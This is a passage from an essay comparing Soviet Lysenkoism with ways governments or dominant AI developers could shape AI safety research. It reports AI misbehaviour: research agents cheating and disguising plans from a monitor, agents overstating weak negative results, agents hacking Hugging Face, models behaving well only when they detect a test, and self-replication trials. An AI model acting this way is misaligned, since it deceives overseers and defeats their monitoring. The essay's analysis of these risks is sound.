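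CAISI needs the money. It gets $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets almost six times as much according to Transformer, or about eight times as much according to the Associated Press. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July Trump's chief science official, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers that more resources would help. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the government might still be able to silence it just as easily.

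CAISI is the closest American parallel to Soviet biology, because the government has removed one director, apparently for his connections, and silenced its researchers. But officials are not known to have told CAISI what to conclude. They also have no similar control over METR, British testers or university laboratories, whereas the Soviet decrees of August 1948 left geneticists nowhere else in the country to work.

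### Instructions to research partners

A government can also influence outside scientists through the agreements they sign to work with it. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, had sent new instructions to members of its AI safety consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to contribute, and now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in models.

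Members could keep studying safety in their own time and publish what they found, so the instruction only changed priorities. Members could also infer from it which words to avoid. A group wanting to stay on good terms with NIST could call its work on misaligned models "security" or "reliability", much as Luk'ianenko called his wheat breeding Michurinist. The research might be just as good, but anyone who counted federal projects on "AI safety" would wrongly conclude that the work had stopped.

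Four months later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave some evidence that the government had not banned AI safety science. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but it also recommended a government-funded research programme on how AI models work internally, how people can control them and how to make them withstand attack. These are central problems in AI safety science.

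### The order on "woke AI"

A government that buys a lot of software can set conditions on it without passing a law. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

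If a company breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model. Guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025 made compliance fairly easy, since a company could largely satisfy it by providing documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

A later government could use the order's method to impose a view of AI safety, although the order itself doesn't address whether AI is safe. Officials would only need to add "AI alarmism" to the list of dogmas. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company might instead adjust the model that everyone uses. Millions of people would then get the official view when they asked a chatbot about AI risk.

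A rule requiring truthful answers does little to prevent this, because the agency buying the model also judges whether its answers are true. The Soviet practice criterion had the same weakness.

Even so, a procurement rule reaches researchers only indirectly. A scientist whose findings contradicted a government chatbot could still publish them.

### How a funding rule shrank gun research

A government can greatly affect a scientific field without banning any conclusion, as the United States has shown. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, linked keeping a gun at home to nearly three times the risk of a homicide there. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, then pressed Congress to abolish the CDC centre that funded such work.

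The centre survived, but in 1996 Congress barred it from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million from the centre's budget, exactly what the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and assigned the sum to brain injuries.

The rule allowed research but left officials to guess where research ended and advocacy began. After losing $2.6 million, they had reason to fear that a wrong guess could lead to further cuts. A study showing that guns are dangerous could look like an argument for controlling them, so the safest course was to fund almost nothing. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the CDC was asking researchers to notify it before they published anything on firearms, and was passing these notices to the National Rifle Association.

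According to the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns, CDC spending on the subject had fallen by 96% by 2012. David Stark and Nigam Shah published a more careful comparison in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. For each leading cause of death in the United States, they calculated how much research money and how many publications it would normally attract, given the number of people it killed. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence received $22 million in federal research money, 1.6% of the expected $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5% of the expected total of about 38,900.

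The funding rule cannot explain all of that gap, since the CDC had spent only a few million dollars a year on gun research before 1996. Murders also fell sharply in the late 1990s, which probably made the subject seem less urgent. But the rule hindered the field's growth, because few young scientists will choose a speciality that the main public funder is afraid to support.

The congressman behind the rule, Jay Dickey, later regretted its effect. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC centre, jointly called for new research. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and for 2020 it provided $25 million, which the CDC shared with the National Institutes of Health. The 1996 wording remained in force throughout, which suggests that the lack of money and the fear of losing more caused most of the harm to research.

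AI safety science is partly protected from such a rule because developers and philanthropists pay for much of it. A federal funding cut would hurt university research most and leave more of the field dependent on developers, who have their own publication rules.

The surviving research on guns differs from the research that survived 1948 because American scientists who found money elsewhere could report either that guns were dangerous or that they were not. Their papers were still useful evidence, but there were far too few of them.

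### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promises have no legal force, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

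The Accord does not endorse any view of how dangerous AI is, but it could help to establish one if officials treated a favourable audit as settling the question. A company that can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and end the arrangement has most of the powers that Ethyl had over the Bureau of Mines.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. In an interview quoted by Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". But two weeks later he told a television interviewer that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering a legal duty to report such incidents. Mandatory reports would make it harder for companies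 to hide warning signs, at least from the government.

The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). One is "model control and accountability", which is close to the alignment problem. The council's members include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

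The choice of members can determine a panel's conclusion before it meets, as it probably did with the panel on lead that left out Patterson. So a useful early sign will be whether the council consults researchers who consider misalignment a serious danger, and whether it publishes their objections if it disagrees.

### China

China's government has far more power over its scientists than the American government does, and it already sets many rules for AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political ones such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A developer must test its model on a large bank of questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

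These documents impose official doctrines about politics and history on the models. However, the state's published position is that loss of control is a real danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take power from humans. The 2025 version gives more attention to preventing loss of control.

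Chinese researchers publish alarming results, including some about Chinese products. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for a model from the American company Meta. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools, so the trials showed that the models could do it, not that they would try to escape on their own. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", but placed some in a middle zone where models need stronger safeguards.

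China therefore does not seem to have an official doctrine that its AI is safe. The published research is weaker evidence for this than it would be in a freer country, because the results fit what the state already says, and outsiders cannot see which papers researchers decided not to write. Nobody has tested what would happen to a Chinese scientist who showed that a model the party relied on was seriously misaligned.

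China's handling of research on the origin of COVID-19 is a worrying precedent for AI safety. In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted notices that papers on the subject needed approval from central government officials before publication, and then took the notices down. The government had evidently come to have a strong interest in one answer. It could develop a similar interest in one answer about AI as quickly as Mao's party turned on the geneticists it had rehabilitated in 1956.

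### Legislatures, courts and foreign regulators

Unlike a Soviet geneticist in 1948, an American safety researcher can turn to a court, a rival party or a regional government, and can also take evidence abroad.

The European Commission is the strongest foreign regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, including American models sold in Europe. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might adopt a mistaken view of its own, but the White House could not stop it from testing a model that American officials had declared safe.

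American states could also impose a view through laws on auditing and certifying AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The state's AB 1405, from the same year, would make AI auditors register with the state and would let people report their misconduct.

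The two California bills complement each other. Developers who can choose among certifiers have an incentive to choose a lenient one, and a register would at least help the state identify bad auditors. Certifiers might instead all adopt the same test and miss the same problems.

Trump has tried to limit such state laws. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he needs judges or Congress to agree.

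American courts have made roughly the same distinction between priorities and conclusions. In 1991 the Supreme Court let the government bar doctors from recommending abortion within a programme it funded. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require American health groups to declare their opposition to prostitution to receive AIDS funding. By this reasoning, a president could probably refuse to fund alignment research, but could not require a university to declare AI safe to receive a grant for something else.

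CAISI's staff have much less protection. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which would include a model assessment. Lawsuits for government records can also be slow. In November the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

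Congress can apply more pressure. Its members began asking in August, when Trump's party controlled both houses, why CAISI had stopped publishing. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that Democrats won both houses in November. From January their committees will be able to subpoena the unpublished assessments, though the administration may argue that the classified ones must stay secret.

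## How a dominant AI developer could impose a view of AI safety

A government usually has to get access from the developer before it can test a new AI model. Lysenko's opponents did not need such access. Wheat, tomatoes and fruit flies are available in many countries, so Hans Stubbe could repeat the grafting experiments in East Germany without asking Moscow. Outside researchers cannot reproduce a model like Claude, so if its developer refuses access, they have to study other models and guess whether the results apply.

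A developer would be dominant if it were so far ahead that no rival's model could substitute for its own. No company is in that position in late 2026, but developers already have most of the powers a dominant one could use, and they have used several.

### Access to models and computing power

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. Researchers need the weights to run the model privately, record the calculations inside it or retrain it to see what changes. Otherwise, they can only send the model questions and read the answers.

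This difference matters because models may recognise when they are being tested. A researcher with the weights could look for internal activity that appears in tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it, and check whether the model still behaves well.

Some companies publish their models' weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that these three companies no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. An outsider who discovered a fault that worsens with more training data could not work out how severe it should be in those systems.

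Outsiders also lack the money to build a comparable model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski estimates that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model is in the billions of dollars. This estimate supports his case for a shared research centre funded by public and philanthropic money, but few people would dispute the figure.

Konwinski also describes a policy Anthropic adopted that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected, and the company dropped it. Although the policy was not aimed at safety research, a safety researcher whom the company mistook for a competitor would have measured a weaker model than the real one, with no way of knowing.

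Outside evaluators can get much closer to a model if the developer agrees, but the developer sets the terms. In October 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

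That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI would be valuable to its rivals. The redactions still weaken the assessment, because METR found that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't interpret it themselves. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, whereas readers of the Bureau of Mines study in 1924 had no such warning.

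Outside criticism can still be useful under these conditions. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had based a finding in its February risk report mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote this version of the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the company was at least willing to revise the report.

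### What companies let their researchers publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

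Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports claims by unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the claims are true, the published papers would make both companies' products look better than the full results would. That is more serious than an embargo on valuable methods, which protects a company's lead but need not distort anyone's view of safety. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Nobody outside the company can count the papers it held back.

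In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do to jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the story. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September after growing frustrated with the limits on publishing. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company. At least one other member of the economic research team had left.

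OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. He argued that it should also build solutions because it put AI into the world. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it gives managers a reason to hold back findings about problems they can't yet solve, which may include misalignment.

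A developer can also protect a product by delaying its safety report. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual report. On 2 April a spokesperson called the report "forthcoming", but Google had still not published one a week later. It did so later that month. For the first few weeks, people were using a model whose risks only Google had assessed. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

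### Departures, closed teams and grants

A developer can change the balance of opinion among its safety staff without persuading anyone, if those who disagree leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

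Suppose 20 of 30 safety researchers think a product is too dangerous to release. If 14 of them leave, the share who think so falls from 67% to 38%, though nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who then surveyed the remaining researchers would find a majority in favour of release. This resembles industrial selection, except that the researchers select themselves by leaving.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising never to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. When journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat had probably kept some people quiet.

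The company also closed whole teams. In May 2024 it dissolved the group that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving the staff to other teams. Reassigned staff can keep their views and their salaries, but they no longer have a manager whose job is to report bad news to the company's leaders, and some safety questions may no longer be assigned to anyone.

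Grants extend a developer's influence to universities. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on aligning very capable systems and named the approaches it found promising. One was using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, an approach OpenAI was developing itself. Such grants pay for work that might not otherwise happen, and a few years of funding from one company does not create another Kehoe laboratory. But the grants could still lead a small field to concentrate on methods that share the same weaknesses, particularly if students choose topics that companies will fund.

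### AI systems as safety researchers

The Soviet state had to rely on human biologists, many of whom privately disagreed with it. Breeders such as Luk'ianenko kept using genetics, which preserved knowledge that others could use when the penalties ended. A developer whose AI systems do its safety research might be able to train them to favour its conclusions, leaving no private dissent to draw on later.

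Developers already give AI a large part of their research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. The 26% figure was for August, up from below 1% in February, and no work had reached AL5.

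Anthropic produced this figure from its own records, such as internal messages, and used its own models to rate the tasks. The figure covers all AI research, not only safety research. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research but about 12% of the AI-driven part, so safety research may depend on AI agents somewhat more than other research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing.

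People see very little of what these agents do. About 30,000 were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that deletes files, but human reviewers would probably not see a case where an agent chose a slightly too easy safety test.

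### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence of what such agents can do for alignment comes from Anthropic itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in smaller models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

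1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others proposed training methods. Each wrote a short paper about its method, which it could not change after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.
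5. The agents shared their scores and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tests. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving results on only the easiest test.

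For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost all simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

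In a further experiment, which resembles what a developer would do in practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had therefore done much of the measurable work of aligning Opus 4.8.

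The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the caught methods became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

A dominant developer could influence the results through its choice of tests, even if its agents did not cheat. As Chen and colleagues point out, the agents can reduce only faults that someone has already defined and learned to measure. If the developer omitted a fault or measured it with an easy test, the agents would report rising scores and no problem. Soviet officials judged vernalization in much the same way.

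The 1,601 methods the agents proposed were also less varied than their number might suggest. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% came from one family of methods. Other instances of the same model approved the agents' code and reviewed suspected cheating, so they could have the same blind spots as the agents. Thirty thousand agents running on similar models could also share blind spots, so they shouldn't be counted as 30,000 independent researchers.

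Outsiders can check this experiment. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, and the main target models have public weights, so a university could repeat it with agents from another company, except for the part that used the unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

### An independent test of AI researchers

It is less clear whether AI agents can investigate a question when nobody supplies the tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents, based on Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus processors for experiments.

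The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas close to the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both stopped with more than half of their credit unspent.

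The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model. Newer models may already do better.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, since much of AI research is engineering. But it suggests that agents could give false reassurance even if nobody trained them to. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In a safety study, a negative result often means that the test found no danger. If a weak test raises an alarm for 20% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a reassuring result is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as probable from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Ten independent reassuring results would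 multiply the odds of safety by only about 3.

The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the AI reviewing tools they consulted. However, they did not hide or misrepresent data, and they dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments did not support them. This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment had told them which answer was wanted.

### Owners' views in models

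A developer can influence a model's answers at several stages. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes how the methods developers use to make models safer could also be used for censorship. A company can remove unwanted material from the training data, which is expensive but affects what the model knows. After the initial training, it can reward answers it likes. It can also add hidden instructions to each conversation, which is cheap and easy to reverse.

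The clearest case of an owner's views reaching a model involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users who asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict saw it search for Musk's posts before answering, although its visible instructions did not tell it to. xAI said the model had inferred that it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and changed the instructions. An owner's opinion can therefore shape a model's answers even if the owner has not asked for that.

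Political censorship in Chinese models is deliberate and easier to measure. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

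There is evidence that some Western models censor themselves when users write in simplified Chinese, because the available training text reflects Chinese censorship. A view of AI safety could spread in the same way. If a dominant developer's agents wrote most of the papers on alignment, other companies would train their models on those papers, and the models might reproduce the papers' assumptions.

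These cases show that an owner can influence a model's answers about politics. None of them involved a model's judgement of its own safety, but the same training methods would work on other subjects. A trained bias in safety research would be harder to find. Anyone can ask a public chatbot about Tiananmen Square, but only the company can examine the agents that design its experiments, and it might train them differently from its public model.

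Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators could give the research agents experiments containing a hidden danger and measure how often the agents report it. This would be more informative than the outside audits in the White House Accord if those auditors saw only what a company chose to show them.

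### Disclosures against a developer's own interest

Developers have also published a lot that makes them look bad. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. It also paused some training, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, but it could have tried to hide its role.

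A less dramatic admission may be better evidence of openness. OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Developers read the text a model produces as it works on a problem, partly to catch harmful plans, so OpenAI was reporting that one of its safeguards had weakened. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this.

In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company had evidently let its staff produce an unwelcome result and had acted on it at some cost. But the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, and outsiders still could not examine the tests.

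In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. By 18 September the number of signatories had reached 1,386, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

The letter was much less dangerous to sign than the Letter of Three Hundred. Its signatories worked for several competing companies, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also urging a slower pace. The letter shows that employees can call for caution in public, but it is weaker evidence that they could publish an experiment showing that their employer's best-selling model is misaligned.

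### Several developers or one

Competition helps to explain this openness. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published faults they found. A researcher who leaves one company can work for another, as Patterson could turn to other funders. A developer that hides a danger also risks a rival discovering it.

Suppose a danger affects every developer's models, and each company that finds it has a 50% chance of hiding it. If there is only one developer, the public has a 50% chance of never hearing about the danger. If there are four and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hide it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But competition is much less likely to reveal a fault in one company's private model, and four companies with the same commercial interest may not decide independently.

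Competition also gives companies a reason to keep information secret. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting information from other developers, and DeepMind's embargo was meant to preserve Google's lead. A dominant developer would have less need for secrecy, but outsiders would also have less power to make it disclose information.

We can therefore learn little from the disclosures of 2026 about how a dominant developer would behave. Its critics might have no comparable model to test and no equally capable company to join. Its AI agents could be doing most of the safety research, and outside evaluators would be tempted to use the same agents because they were the best available. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the company was honest.

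## Arguments for and against the comparison

The case for treating Lysenko as a precedent for AI safety science has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A dominant government or AI developer benefits when people believe its AI is safe.
2. It controls the jobs, money and access of the researchers who might show that the AI is unsafe.
3. Mistakes about safety become visible late, or in ways that are easy to explain away.
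4. Nobody outside its control can do research good enough to expose a mistake.
5. Therefore, if it endorses a false belief that its AI is safe, that belief will persist, perhaps until the AI does serious harm.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The lead industry's view, for example, began to fail once Patterson could measure lead without its help.

The argument is also incomplete, because the dominant actor might want to know the truth about its own AI. It would suffer if an AI it had called safe turned against it, even though it certainly profits from a reputation for safety. Lysenko's errors, by contrast, never left Stalin short of food.

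### Writers who defend parts of the argument

*Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defends something close to the premises about control and independent research. It is mainly about the danger that AI could let a handful of people make every important decision. It argues that powerful companies and governments will have reasons to hide what they do, and warns that people may come to depend on AI advisers that are "subtly biased in favour of the companies that built them".

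The article illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds AI that can do AI research as well as people. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The advisers favour Apex in ways too subtle for less advanced models to detect. When the president proposes blocking a merger, the council's AI forecasts economic collapse and the proposal fails. The same advisers could just as easily tell the council that Apex's next model was safe.

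Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that her big worry was that maybe "society's ability to understand what's even happening will get eroded". She said powerful people might create confusion deliberately, or technology might change too fast for anyone to follow. She also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, so her worry is mostly about the future. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, the political scientist Phil Hackemann said that authoritarian regimes and other powerful actors already use AI to manipulate facts.

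The pseudonymous blogger Tetraspace makes the comparison directly in *Alignment to Evil*, an essay about what would happen if a dictator controlled the development of an extremely powerful AI. Tetraspace suggests that the dictator's dislike of bad news would get in the way, because alignment is a precise technical problem. If a ruler fires subordinates for gloomy reports about it, "you don't solve alignment, you just die." Tetraspace likens this to Stalin, who hired Lysenko, fired geneticists and failed to increase harvests.

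### Whether a ruler would protect alignment experts

Tetraspace raises the main objection to the comparison, that Stalin also hired nuclear physicists and got an atomic bomb. A ruler who wanted an obedient AI could likewise choose experts for both loyalty and competence, and listen to them.

Such a ruler would have strong motives to do so. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may hesitate to use AI to seize it if they think the AI might turn on them. Companies have a commercial motive too. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), an essay about the history of alignment research, wrote: "If you can't align a model you can't deploy it."

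The objection assumes only that leaders tend to listen to experts when failure would be obvious and would hurt the leaders themselves. It does not depend on the doubtful story that the bomb saved Soviet physics from a purge. But failure to align an AI, unlike failure to build a bomb, may not be obvious, because a misaligned model can behave well when it detects that it is being tested.

Models that recognise tests and behave well in them can weaken the evidence as much as frightening the researchers does. Suppose models recognise 90% of tests and behave perfectly in those. With the earlier alarm rates of 80% for unsafe models and 10% for safe ones, an unsafe model passes 92% of the time and a safe one 99%. A pass is then only 1.08 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one, the same ratio as when researchers hid 90% of alarms. But here every researcher is honest, so a ruler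 could still be wrong even if he protected his experts and believed everything they told him.

People who work on alignment disagree about how serious this problem is. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, outlined a plan for developing AI in successive generations, each of which must not take over or sabotage safety work and must be capable enough to help make the next one safe. Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that developers lack "a solid feedback signal on how close you are to takeover", so they could believe the plan was working until it failed. He compared a developer to a British governor of India, who could stay in control only as long as the far more numerous Indians remained divided. A quiet year would have given the governor little evidence of how long his control would last.

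The events of 2026 are evidence for the other side, because people noticed misbehaviour, such as the Hugging Face break-in, before it caused a catastrophe. A commenter who writes as Raemon argued that companies were bound to run into such incidents eventually. Chief executives and politicians then start to pay attention, and researchers get real examples of misalignment to study.

This reply is partly right. Some misaligned models will misbehave early and openly, and a developer that depends on them has good reason to find out why. But the incidents people noticed are a poor guide to how many they missed. Even a visible failure will not correct a mistaken view if the patron accepts a convenient explanation, as Stalin did when Lysenko blamed saboteurs for the failure of vernalization. A developer could similarly blame a model's misbehavior on a badly designed test.

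The comparison with Lysenko is therefore most convincing when a model's fault stays hidden in tests and ordinary use until the model gets an opportunity it has never had before. With cruder faults, a ruler would probably act more as Stalin did with his physicists.

Tetraspace fears that competent people might help a dictator because they want humanity to survive. If they refused, he would hire someone worse, so they would stay loyal and steer him around each disaster. Tetraspace compares them to White House staff who taped together documents that Donald Trump had torn up, which protected him from the legal consequences. Soviet breeders protected Lysenko in much the same way when they used genetics under his name.

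### Differences in the science and the penalties

A sceptic could reasonably question whether anyone can suppress the truth about AI safety when nobody has found it yet. Genetics had a settled core in 1948, and decades of breeding experiments gave Lysenko's opponents good reason to be sure he was wrong. AI safety science has no such core, and its researchers disagree even about what belongs to the field. Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment research and work that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. Marks wrote that many researchers who study the inner workings of models consider their field unhealthy and full of shoddy work.

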